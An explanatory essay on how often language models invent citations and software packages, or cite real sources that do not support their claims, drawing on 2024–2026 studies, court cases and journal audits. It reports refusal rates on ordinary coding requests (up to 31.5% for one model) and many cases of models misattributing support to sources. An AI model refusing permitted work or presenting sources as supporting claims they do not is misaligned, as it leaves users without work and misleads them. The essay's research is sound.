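In *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026), Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College who used to check citations for the *Stanford Law Review*, compares listing an invented reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit. He says such references are "so obviously wrong that they don't damage the literature", and that citing a real source for something it doesn't say is "much worse". "Obviously" is too strong, since peer reviewers miss many invented references. But a reader who looks up a misused article will find it, and must then read enough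 of it to notice the problem, whereas a search for an invented one finds nothing.

Figures from medicine support Miller on how common the two problems are. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis which found that almost 17% of the statements attributed to a source in medical publications were inaccurate. About half of those errors were major, so roughly one statement in 12 seriously misrepresented its source. Topaz's audit, published in The Lancet, found about one invented reference in every 22,000. Even if the audit missed nine out of ten invented references, serious misrepresentation would still be well over a hundred times as common.

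### When a citation counts as data

Resnik and Hosseini distinguish three citation faults using examples about Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Dating the book to 1963 is a minor bibliographic error. Citing it to support the claim that ethical standards help science progress is "contextually inaccurate", because Kuhn made no such claim in it. Citing a 1998 book by Kuhn on the ethics of science is a hallucinated citation, because he never wrote one.

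They also consider how the paper uses the reference. Most references give credit, supply background or justify a method, and the findings don't depend on them. But the cited works are the evidence in a review article, and in bibliometric research, which looks for patterns in the published literature. Suppose a review reports that five of 100 articles mention a side effect of a drug. If none of the five exists, the review has no evidence for the side effect.

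Resnik and Hosseini argue that in such cases an invented citation can be fabricated data, and therefore research misconduct under US federal rules. The author need not have meant to deceive, because the rules also cover recklessness, which the US Public Health Service defines as "indifference to a known risk" of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. They argue that an author who uses a chatbot and checks nothing is reckless, because chatbots are known to invent citations. They admit that this reading is new, and that the people who wrote the rules probably weren't thinking about invented citations. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, is more cautious. She told Retraction Watch that misconduct includes an element of intent and that an author's institution should decide whether it occurred.

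Hosseini called Topaz's audit "simplistic" because it counted a passing reference the same as one that a paper's conclusions depend on. He told Retraction Watch that the audit was "low-hanging fruit" and showed only the "tip of the iceberg". He thinks the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are partly right but inaccurate, biased or incomplete, which "we are far from being able to even detect".

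This is a good reason to read the audit's total with caution, but invented references are still worth counting. There are too many references for anyone to judge by hand what each one does in its paper. The audit also found that the rate of invented references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and reviews are where Resnik and Hosseini expect invented references to affect findings directly.

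Hosseini thinks that inaccurate citations are the bigger problem, yet he and Resnik classify the misuse of a real source as poor scholarship and never as misconduct. The review of side effects would be just as wrong if the five articles existed but didn't mention the side effect. The best reason for treating misused and invented sources differently is that the federal definition of misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion, and an author can honestly misread only an article that exists.

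Editors disagree about whether the role a reference plays in a paper should matter. Bauchner and Rivara, the former medical editors, would retract every affected paper regardless of that role. Resnik and Topaz would retract a paper only if its results depend on the invented references. The British Educational Research Association, whose journals removed 19 papers with suspected AI-generated references in May 2026, told Grove that its editors consider the severity and context of the errors. The ACL conference was stricter and asked whether each cited work existed.

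### Real cases with invented holdings

Courts see the same problem when a lawyer cites a real decision for something it does not say. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, Richard Rollo's side responded to a warning about invented quotations by deleting the quotation marks, according to Judge Will's order of July 1, 2026.

The opponents reported the invented quotations on January 27, and Rollo's side filed a corrected brief the next day. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the claim that Delaware courts recognise fiduciaries, such as company directors, as almost always having a financial stake aligned with the company's. *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such claim.

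The opponents then listed the remaining errors. Rollo's side replied on January 29 that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced", and complained that the opponents should have raised the matter privately first. Will answered that when a lawyer submits false citations to a court, there is nothing to negotiate. She ordered Rollo to explain why the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false propositions, and whether he had read the decisions before filing it.

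*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes the cited cases as real, although Will's order also mentions fictitious citations. Much of the brief, including *Perconti*, would therefore have passed a check that the cited cases existed. Rollo's clients still won that stage of the case in February, after their opponents had exposed the errors.

A federal prosecutor filed a pleading with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. When the court demanded an explanation, he said he had filed a draft by mistake, but did not mention that the errors came from an AI platform. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the Justice Department's internal ethics office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

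Misstated holdings are probably harder to count than invented cases. UNC Law Library says that courts tend to recognise the more obvious "fake case" and "fake quote from a real case", while misrepresentations of real decisions are "trickier". A judge can search a decision for a quotation but has to read it to tell whether a summary is wrong, and lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means.

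### How often a model's real sources fail to support the claim

Several 2026 studies measured how often models cite real sources that don't support the claims they're cited for. For *OpenBioRQ* (2026), Jeong gave three models unsolved biomedical research questions and ten tools for searching medical and scientific databases. Of the 4,863 citations the models produced, only about 35 (0.7%) had an identifier that led to no record.

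A model then compared the title and abstract of each real source with the claim. It rated 37.4% of the sources as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. In one of the failures, an answer gave roughly the right figure for how well a COVID-19 vaccine works, but cited an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

The 15.9% is uncertain. The judge, GLM-5.1, was one of the three models being tested, although it rated its own citations the worst. A second judge from another developer, Claude Opus 4.7, put the figure at 10.6%. People without medical expertise checked a small sample and flagged fewer sources than the models did. Medical experts have not yet checked the verdicts.

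Most such studies use models as judges, which is a weakness. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with web search judged whether each of 100 references was valid. Half of them were, so guessing would have scored about 50%, but the models averaged 38%. Judging whether a source supports a claim is a different task, but the result is a reason to treat the studies' exact percentages with caution.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links in response to 130 questions. A program paired each claim with its link and fetched the page, and a model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on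 the model.

This method may overcount failures. The judge had to fail any claim it was uncertain about. The program also treated a single link at the end of a passage as the source for every unlinked sentence before it, though some of those sentences may have been the model's own commentary.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The pages stayed on topic, so the models were still finding suitable sources but matching claims to them less accurately. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models had too much material to keep track of.

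Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step where such errors arise. They studied three open-source research systems in which some components search and summarise and a main component assembles the report. They checked a sample of sentences from each component against the material that component had received. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences, while one that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

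In the AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose in the main component. About 31% of these were claims that the component's material didn't fully support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source it had relied on. Hirsch and colleagues instructed the main component not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the original sources instead of another component's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by only about five percentage points, so most of the problem remained.

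The table compares the two kinds of failure. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the studies define a failure differently.

| | Source missing | Real source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Published medical papers | About 0.005% of references | About 8% of attributed statements |
| Three models with biomedical search tools (Jeong) | 0.7% of citations | 10.6% or 15.9% of real citations, depending on the judge |
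| 11 commercial models searching the web (Onweller and colleagues) | Up to 6% of links did not work | 23% to 61% of claims |

A link can also fail because of a paywall or a timeout, so the web addresses that models invented were probably rarer than 6%.

Models that can search misuse real sources much more often than they invent sources. Without search, invention can be more common, as the low scores of models citing from memory suggest. Search gives a model real sources to cite, but the model still has to match each one to the right claim.

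### Invented references as a sign of neglect

People who want strict penalties reply that an invented reference matters because of what it suggests about the rest of the work. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for his work on research integrity, told Grove that such references are an "easy screening mechanism" for poor papers. He asks why anyone should trust authors to examine their data properly if they don't check their references. Dietterich defended arXiv's one-year suspensions with a similar argument. Sanders rejects the excuse that a paper's main conclusions are unaffected, because readers can no longer trust the paper.

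Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher, has reported suspected invented references in education journals. He thinks invented references usually mean that a model wrote much of the paper, which is otherwise hard to prove because programs that detect AI writing are unreliable.

This argument works even if an invented reference does no harm, as long as careless papers contain more invented references. Some evidence from the courts fits the argument. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had signed filings containing both fabricated and misrepresented authority. In *Leiske*, the invented quotations led the opponents to look harder, and they found similar problems in an earlier brief. But courts tend to look this closely only after someone has found a fault, so these cases can't show how often an apparently clean brief misstates the law.

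The evidence from journals is also indirect. Topaz told Retraction Watch that invented references are concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers. He said this is consistent with where others have seen less rigorous peer review. He would not name the publishers with the highest rates, because a comparison that ignored the number and type of papers each one publishes would be misleading. A direct test would compare how often real references support the claims in papers with invented references and in papers without them. Sanders and Vainker do not make this comparison.

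Invented references are probably stronger evidence that nobody checked a paper when there are more of them. A single one is weak evidence, because Topaz himself checked a reference list and still let one through, and Miller points out that economics papers pass back and forth between several co-authors, so errors can get in. In one paper in Topaz's audit, 18 of 30 references appear to be invented, and it is much harder to believe that anyone checked that paper.

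A list without invented references is even weaker evidence of care. Jeong also had a model write reference answers to the biomedical questions. In a sample of these answers, nearly all the identifiers worked, but about 74% of the cited works didn't support the claim they were cited for. Authors can also run an existence check and delete whatever it flags without reading the remaining sources, much as Rollo's side deleted the quotation marks.

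An editor who read the sources only for papers with invented references would also miss most misuse of real sources in published papers. If 17% of attributed statements are inaccurate, a medical paper with 30 attributed statements contains about five inaccurate ones on average. Topaz's audit found invented references in only about one in 277 papers from early 2026.

Checking whether references exist is quick and takes little time away from checking whether they support the paper's claims, which requires reading them. An editor with time to read only a few should probably start with those that the paper's conclusions depend on, even if every reference exists.

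## Do newer models invent less?

Editors, judges and programmers would have far fewer fakes to catch if models stopped producing them. Models have improved quickly at most tasks, which is a reason to expect newer ones to invent less. The fairest test is to give older and newer models the same requests, as researchers have done for software packages.

### The same coding requests in 2024 and 2026

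Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, took coding requests from popular questions on Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and had a model write others from the descriptions of widely used packages. Sixteen models wrote Python code for these requests, and 14 of them also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 samples. To find out which packages the code needed, the researchers collected the installation commands in it. They also asked the model that had written it, once showing it the code and once showing it only the original request. They then checked each package name against lists of all packages on PyPI or npm in January 2024.

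Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% did not exist. The three commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the names they gave, while the open models, which anyone can download and run, invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

The researchers took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The name reappeared every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A name that keeps reappearing is more useful for slopsquatting, because models will probably suggest it to other people too.

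In April 2026 Churilov gave the same requests to five newer models without search, and in November checked the names they produced against the live registries. The table gives two measures of the result and shows how often each model refused. Churilov counts a response with no usable code as a refusal.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Refusals |
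|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages by mentions and the lowest by responses. Its refusals lower only the rate by responses, because a refusal names no packages but still counts as a response. Excluding refusals, GPT-5.4-mini invented a package in about 3.1% of its responses, which is in the middle of the five models, and Haiku had the lowest rate at about 2.4%. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so it may refuse less often in normal use.

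When measured by mentions, all five newer models did better than the average for 2024's commercial models but worse than that year's best model. So commercial models barely improved on these requests in two years.

DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, invented 4.80% of its packages, which shows that a very large open model can match commercial ones. The apparent improvement since the 2024 study is much larger for open models than for commercial ones, but it may partly reflect size, since nearly all the open models in that study had between 1 billion and 34 billion parameters and DeepSeek V3.2 has 671 billion. Its result is therefore little evidence about the small models that people run on their own computers.

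### How counting rules change the rates

Churilov's November version lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Haiku's invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed mentions, 189 were correct import statements for real packages, such as *PIL* for Pillow. Another 51 named packages that already existed when the model wrote the code, and 44 were strings that no registry would accept as a name. The other 12 were uncertain cases and one spelling variant. None of the five newer models now has a higher rate than the 2024 commercial average, though four of them did under the old count.

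The two studies also collected names differently. Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements because an import name can differ from the package name, as *PIL* does from Pillow. Churilov used both import statements and installation commands, with a list of about 1,150 common import names to recognise such mismatches, but rarer ones still count as inventions. A difference of a percentage point or so between 2024 and 2026 therefore means little.

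Counting rules can matter even more. Some Python modules come with the language, so a package registry may not list them. According to *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), counting these modules as missing packages would have raised the average hallucination rate of eight open models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

The newer models probably look better than they are because the requests are old. In both studies, models invented more packages when the topic had been popular in 2023 than when it was older. Those topics were new to the models of 2024, but models released in 2025 and 2026 have had time to learn about them. The requests have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them. A programmer who asks about a library released this year could see a higher rate of invented packages.

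Other limits have the opposite effect. The models Churilov tested could not look anything up, and some now have successors. Anthropic says hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, is "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but an overall improvement may not extend to package names.

### Small models and misleading requests

Small open models still invent packages often. The eight tested in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* invented between 16.1% and 47.9% of the packages they recommended. Within each family, larger models invented a smaller share. For example, the rate fell from 47.9% in a small Qwen model to 27.6% in a larger one, and from 38.2% to 18.4% between two of Google's Gemma models.

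The request can matter as much as the model. When Raj and Sahu tested their package checker with Llama 3.1 8B, the model ran out of attempts on none of the data-engineering tasks but on 73% of the requests in the group most likely to prompt an invented name. Some of those failures were false alarms by the checker, but probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

A user can also introduce the nonexistent package, perhaps after reading about it in another chatbot's answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a programmer on a deadline asking for help with a package that has never existed on npm. Sixteen of 17 models treated the package as real. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, made the same mistake on a similar request and added that the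 package came from Microsoft. These two examples don't show how often this happens, but they show that a model with a good average can still fail badly on a particular request.

### Citations from memory

The figures for invented citations cannot be read as a single trend, because they come from two tests that asked for references and checked them in different ways. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* recounts an early test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. In the paper's own audit, the rates were 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 11.4% for GPT-5-mini. The "mini" models are also smaller, cheaper versions, so the rise from 18% to 45.3% does not show that OpenAI's models got worse.

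This problem is common across studies. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports published hallucination rates from 18% to 95%. Some of those studies check three details of each reference and others check seven or more, and they use different standards for how wrong a reference must be to count as hallucinated. Even within one study, *GhostCite*, the rate ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

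Comparisons within one test are more informative. *How LLMs Cite* asked ten models for references in four academic fields, without search, and checked the answers against three databases. OpenAI's small model improved greatly from one generation to the next, as the figures above show. Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was the worst of the ten models on references, although it had the lowest rate of invented package mentions in Churilov's test. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one kind of invention will do well on others.

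The results also depend heavily on how strictly the audit defines a hallucination. It scored each reference out of 100 for how well the title, authors and year matched a database record, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Of the references that failed, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, so they were probably real works with some details wrong. Only 6.0% resembled nothing in the databases. With a cutoff of 65, the hallucination rate falls from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, and rises from 19.2% to 22.8% between the two Haiku models. Both trends keep the same direction, but OpenAI's improvement shrinks from fourfold to less than twofold.

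GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same requests. The real works it cited were better known, with a median of 1,036 citations each compared with 743. It may have improved partly by keeping to famous works, which are more likely to be real references but less helpful to a researcher who needs obscure ones. The rate also varied by subject. Across all ten models, it was 26.6% for AI research and 50.1% for structural engineering.

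### Citations with search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models from late 2025 on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. It tested two of them both with and without search. Each conversation had three rounds, with another model asking the follow-up questions. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A separate model then looked up the sources and read them, including PDFs.

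On the research questions, search cut the share of claims with a reference that did not exist or had wrong details from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are fairly reliable, because the checking model agreed with two human readers on 97% of its verdicts about whether a reference was correct.

The next table uses a broader measure. In the first three columns, a claim fails if its reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support it. In the last column, the whole response fails if it contains an invented package, function or setting.

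| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Search helped in most columns, but with it GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming. In research, most of the remaining failures were citations of real sources that didn't support the claim. In programming, invented functions were more common than invented packages, so that column can't be compared with Churilov's rates.

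The test does show progress between versions, with GPT-5.2 beating GPT-5 in all four areas, both with and without reasoning. The rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose hard questions, many about little-known facts. Outside programming, the models made more errors later in a conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer turned up again in later ones. A test with only one question per conversation would not detect either problem.

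*GhostCite*, by contrast, found that search had no consistent effect on the share of invalid citations. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the benefit probably depends on how well a product searches and whether the model uses what it finds. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models given real search results still invented 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. The rate in Jeong's biomedical test was much lower, at 0.7% of citations. These results suggest that search makes invented references much rarer when it works well, but does not eliminate them.

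### Legal questions

The best-known figures for legal tools are now out of date. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, found that early general-purpose chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Legal research companies then added retrieval to their tools, and some advertised them as "hallucination-free". A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found rates of 17% to 33% for such tools. Stanford HAI uses "hallucinate" for making up any false information, so these rates cover more than invented cases.

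*HalluHard*, a newer test by Fan and colleagues, takes 200 of its 250 legal questions from Magesh's study. With reasoning switched on, the failure rate fell from 46.9% for GPT-5 to 33.5% for GPT-5.2. These rates can't be compared directly with those of the older legal tools, because Fan and colleagues counted faulty claims, while the earlier rates are for whole queries. Fan and colleagues also tested general models rather than the products that law firms buy.

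The most useful figure for a court would be the share of citations that refer to nonexistent cases. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that carry out legal tasks in several steps, makes this measurable by separating nonexistent statutes and cases from misuse of real ones. Tests like this don't yet cover successive models, so the evidence supports only the broader claim that newer models make fewer errors on legal questions, but a large share of their legal claims still fail.

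### Company policies

There may be no comparable series for company policies. *HalluHard* has no questions about customer service, and an outsider would struggle to run such a test because companies have different rules and chatbot setups, and only the company can see what its chatbot told customers. The errors by Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 and Cursor's in 2025 are single incidents, so they can't show whether invented policies are becoming more or less common.

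In a test closer to everyday use, OpenAI examined the factual claims in real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing enabled. In results published with GPT-5 in 2025, it found that 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, compared with 9.6% for the standard GPT-5 model and 4.5% for the version that reasons before answering. The reasoning model o3, released after GPT-4o, did only slightly better than GPT-4o, with 12.7% of its claims incorrect.

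This is good evidence that ChatGPT makes fewer factual errors than it did, but weak evidence that a shop's chatbot will state its refund rules correctly, because a general model can improve while the policy pages the chatbot relies on stay vague or out of date. A company could track its own chatbot's errors by asking it the same few hundred customer questions each time the model changes and comparing the answers with its actual rules.

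### When the rate falls and the total rises

Models can invent more references in total even when they invent them at a lower rate, if use grows enough. Suppose models produce 100,000 references a month and invent 10% of them, or 10,000. If the rate then halves while use triples, they invent 5% of 300,000, or 15,000.

The total number of invented references falls only if the rate of invention drops by a larger factor than use grows. A fourfold increase in the number of references people ask for would cancel out the fourfold improvement from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini.

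A single answer can also be longer and contain more citations, which gives the reader more to check. When Fan and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high on the legal questions, the model cited 46% more distinct sources, while the share of faulty claims hardly changed, from 46.2% to 44.8%.

The rate matters to someone deciding how far to trust one answer, but courts, journals and package registries have to deal with the total. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate by mentions in Churilov's test and still named nonexistent packages 1,098 times in just under 40,000 responses. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 27,500 such mentions.

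## Why people accept invented references, and how many get through

An invented reference appears in a journal only if the paper's authors, peer reviewers and editor all fail to look it up or ignore what they find. Looking up a title usually takes a minute or two, but people often skip it, partly because the reference looks right and partly because they assume somebody else has checked.

### What makes a fake convincing

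Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine an invented reference that a model produced for a 2025 study. It credits three psychologists with an article about single-session mental-health treatments in a leading annual review. The first author has published on such treatments and has written papers with the other two. The volume number fits the year, and the page numbers fit the volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give an article, begins like the journal's real ones but leads nowhere.

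An invented reference that names real researchers might convince someone who knows the field more easily than a newcomer, because they would recognise the names. Models also favour well-known names. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in invented references on arXiv had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

The person best placed to spot an invented reference is its supposed author. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, learned from an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of a paper he had posted online in 2021, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and the DOI did not lead to his paper.

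People also judge a reference by where it came from. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca accepted the invented cases because a colleague he trusted had supplied them. In 2025, special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* included a summer reading list that attributed nonexistent books to real authors. The freelancer who compiled it had used AI and not checked the results, according to 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI Hallucinated Books*. Readers had less reason to doubt their newspaper than a chatbot, and some asked their library for the books.

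### Do citations make people trust an answer?

Two experiments in spring 2024 tested whether citations make people trust an answer more. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people put ten questions of their own to a website, which answered using GPT-4. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. The citations were either relevant links or random ones taken from other people's questions. People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy even when the links were random, although random links helped less than relevant ones. They rated answers with five citations no more trustworthy than answers with one.

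Each citation appeared as a number, and its web address showed only when someone moved the mouse over it. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%, and they gave those answers lower ratings. Ding and colleagues suggest that people check when they already distrust an answer, but checking may also have lowered their trust.

In the second experiment of *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI summaries on topics such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links to the same text raised average trust by 0.091 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one made no significant difference to trust, and Li and Aral found no sign that anyone noticed.

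The increase in trust was small, so a few links are unlikely to win over a sceptic. But the bad link didn't measurably reduce trust in the answer, which helps explain how a fake can survive among real references. A list of only fakes might arouse more suspicion. Li and Aral also coloured statements to show how well other sources supported them, and this lowered trust by 0.157 points. A company that wants people to trust its product therefore has more reason to add links than to flag doubtful statements.

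In everyday use, people rarely open the sources that AI tools cite. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States, who clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI summary. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) describes a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT's references attracted the most clicks, at about 12%. People were mostly satisfied with all the chatbots, including some with less accurate references.

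Not clicking on a chatbot's sources is often sensible, since many questions don't matter enough to check. How the chatbot presents its sources may also affect whether people look at them. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence they could open within the answer, for example with a dropdown button.

### The belief that somebody else has checked

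Researchers seem to trust references in much the same way. In a survey of 94 researchers for *GhostCite*, 39 said they copied ready-made reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 had cited a tool's suggested papers without reading them. Among the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they reviewed.

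Many respondents knew that models invent references. Of the 75 who used AI, 31 said they came across such references often or very often. But 86 of the 94 respondents thought that authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations. A reviewer who believes this has less reason to check references, while readers may assume that the reviewer checked them. The survey is small, and the true figures could be worse because people may not admit to careless habits.

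Careless copying is also older than chatbots. For years, the publisher Elsevier showed authors how to format a reference with a made-up example, an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer and two others. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, noticed it because he had once had a colleague called Van de Geer, but he couldn't find the article. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports 398 citations to it in Web of Science, a large citation database, by October 2017.

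Nearly 90% of the citing papers came from conference proceedings, many of them in an Elsevier series. A template for one such conference included the fake article as an example in its reference list, and Harzing concluded that some authors had left it in by mistake instead of replacing it with their own references. But she also read 12 of the most-cited papers and found that eight cited the fake article to support a statement on an unrelated subject, which the template doesn't fully explain. Harzing suspects that these citations came from a software fault combined with numbered references, which don't show the title in the text.

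Fewer than 0.5% of the papers in the Elsevier series contained the mistake, but Harzing reports in an update that the count had passed 500 by 2019. Hundreds of authors had cited a nonexistent article without using a language model and probably without meaning to deceive anyone, and their reviewers and editors had let it through.

An official-looking source can spread an error in the same way. *GhostCite* found 16 conference papers that cited a real article under the same wrong title. It traced the title to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website many conferences use for peer review.

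### How Zhao and colleagues estimate the number

Since a failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented, Zhao and colleagues measured how much more often searches fail now than before people had chatbots. They took 111 million references from four collections of papers. Three mainly hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and they used a 10% sample of its recent papers. They processed the references in four steps:

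1. A program looks up each title in two large databases and finds a match for 95.1%.
2. A language model sets aside items that are not academic references, which leaves 2.33% unmatched.
3. The program extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search, which leaves 1.54%.
4. It searches for the rest in Google Scholar. Whatever is still missing counts as unmatched.

The unmatched rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the normal rate of error and use a regression over time to estimate any rise above it, which they count as invention. For example, a collection might have 1,000,000 references in 2022, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are unmatched, and 1,200,000 in 2025, of which 10,800 (0.9%) are unmatched.

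- Unmatched references expected at the old rate: 1,200,000 × 0.005 = 6,000
- Unmatched references found: 10,800
- Estimated inventions: 10,800 − 6,000 = 4,800, or 0.4% of all references

The calculation doesn't show which 4,800 of the 10,800 are invented. It also assumes that ordinary failures stay at 0.5%. If ordinary failures had risen to 0.6% because authors had started citing more works that the databases don't cover, only 3,600 would be invented.

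Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is probably too low, because they looked only for nonexistent titles and allowed for small differences in wording. The fourth step can also miss fakes that authors have copied from one another, because it accepts a title that several papers cite. The made-up article from Elsevier's instructions would probably pass this step.

Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, invented references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. Although SSRN had the highest rate, PubMed Central is so large that it accounted for 8,140 of the month's roughly 12,700 invented references, all in journal articles that should have gone through peer review. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimate a total of 146,932 for the year.

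They also checked whether a few very bad papers were responsible for the rise. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to 10% of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only about 0.1 points. So the typical affected paper has one or two fakes in a mostly genuine list, which makes the fakes harder to notice.

### How many get past moderators and reviewers

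arXiv's moderators screen papers before they appear, with help from software, but they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were therefore keeping out many of the worst papers. They accept far more papers than they reject, however, and 78.8% of the invented references got through. This was before arXiv began suspending authors for such references.

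Zhao and colleagues tested whether peer review removes invented references by checking the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. They found that 85.3% of the invented references in the preprints remained after publication.

Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a citation checker to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that the program flags about ten times as many problem citations in submitted papers as in published ones, which suggests that publishers catch many of them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, said she had rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

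Both accounts can be true. Editors like Johnston reject the whole paper, whereas Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that a journal eventually published. The 85.3% figure therefore shows that journals rarely remove invented references from papers they accept, but not how many papers with such references they reject. A rejected author can also send the same paper to a less careful journal.

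### The Lancet audit

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, looked for individual invented references instead of estimating a total. They collected 125.6 million references from almost 2.5 million papers that appeared in PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and February 2026. Of these, 97.1 million carried a PubMed identifier, the number the medical database PubMed gives each article it lists. A program compared the article under that number with the details in the reference. If they didn't match, further software filtered out formatting errors and shortened titles, then searched for the title in four databases. A reference counted as fabricated only if the title was in none of them.

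One study found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Three people then independently reviewed 500 entries without seeing the program's verdicts. Based on their reviews, the program's precision was 91%. If that holds for the whole set, about 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated. The reviewers agreed only moderately, which suggests that some cases were hard to judge even by hand. The check didn't measure how many fabricated references the program missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the findings were serious but that the letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

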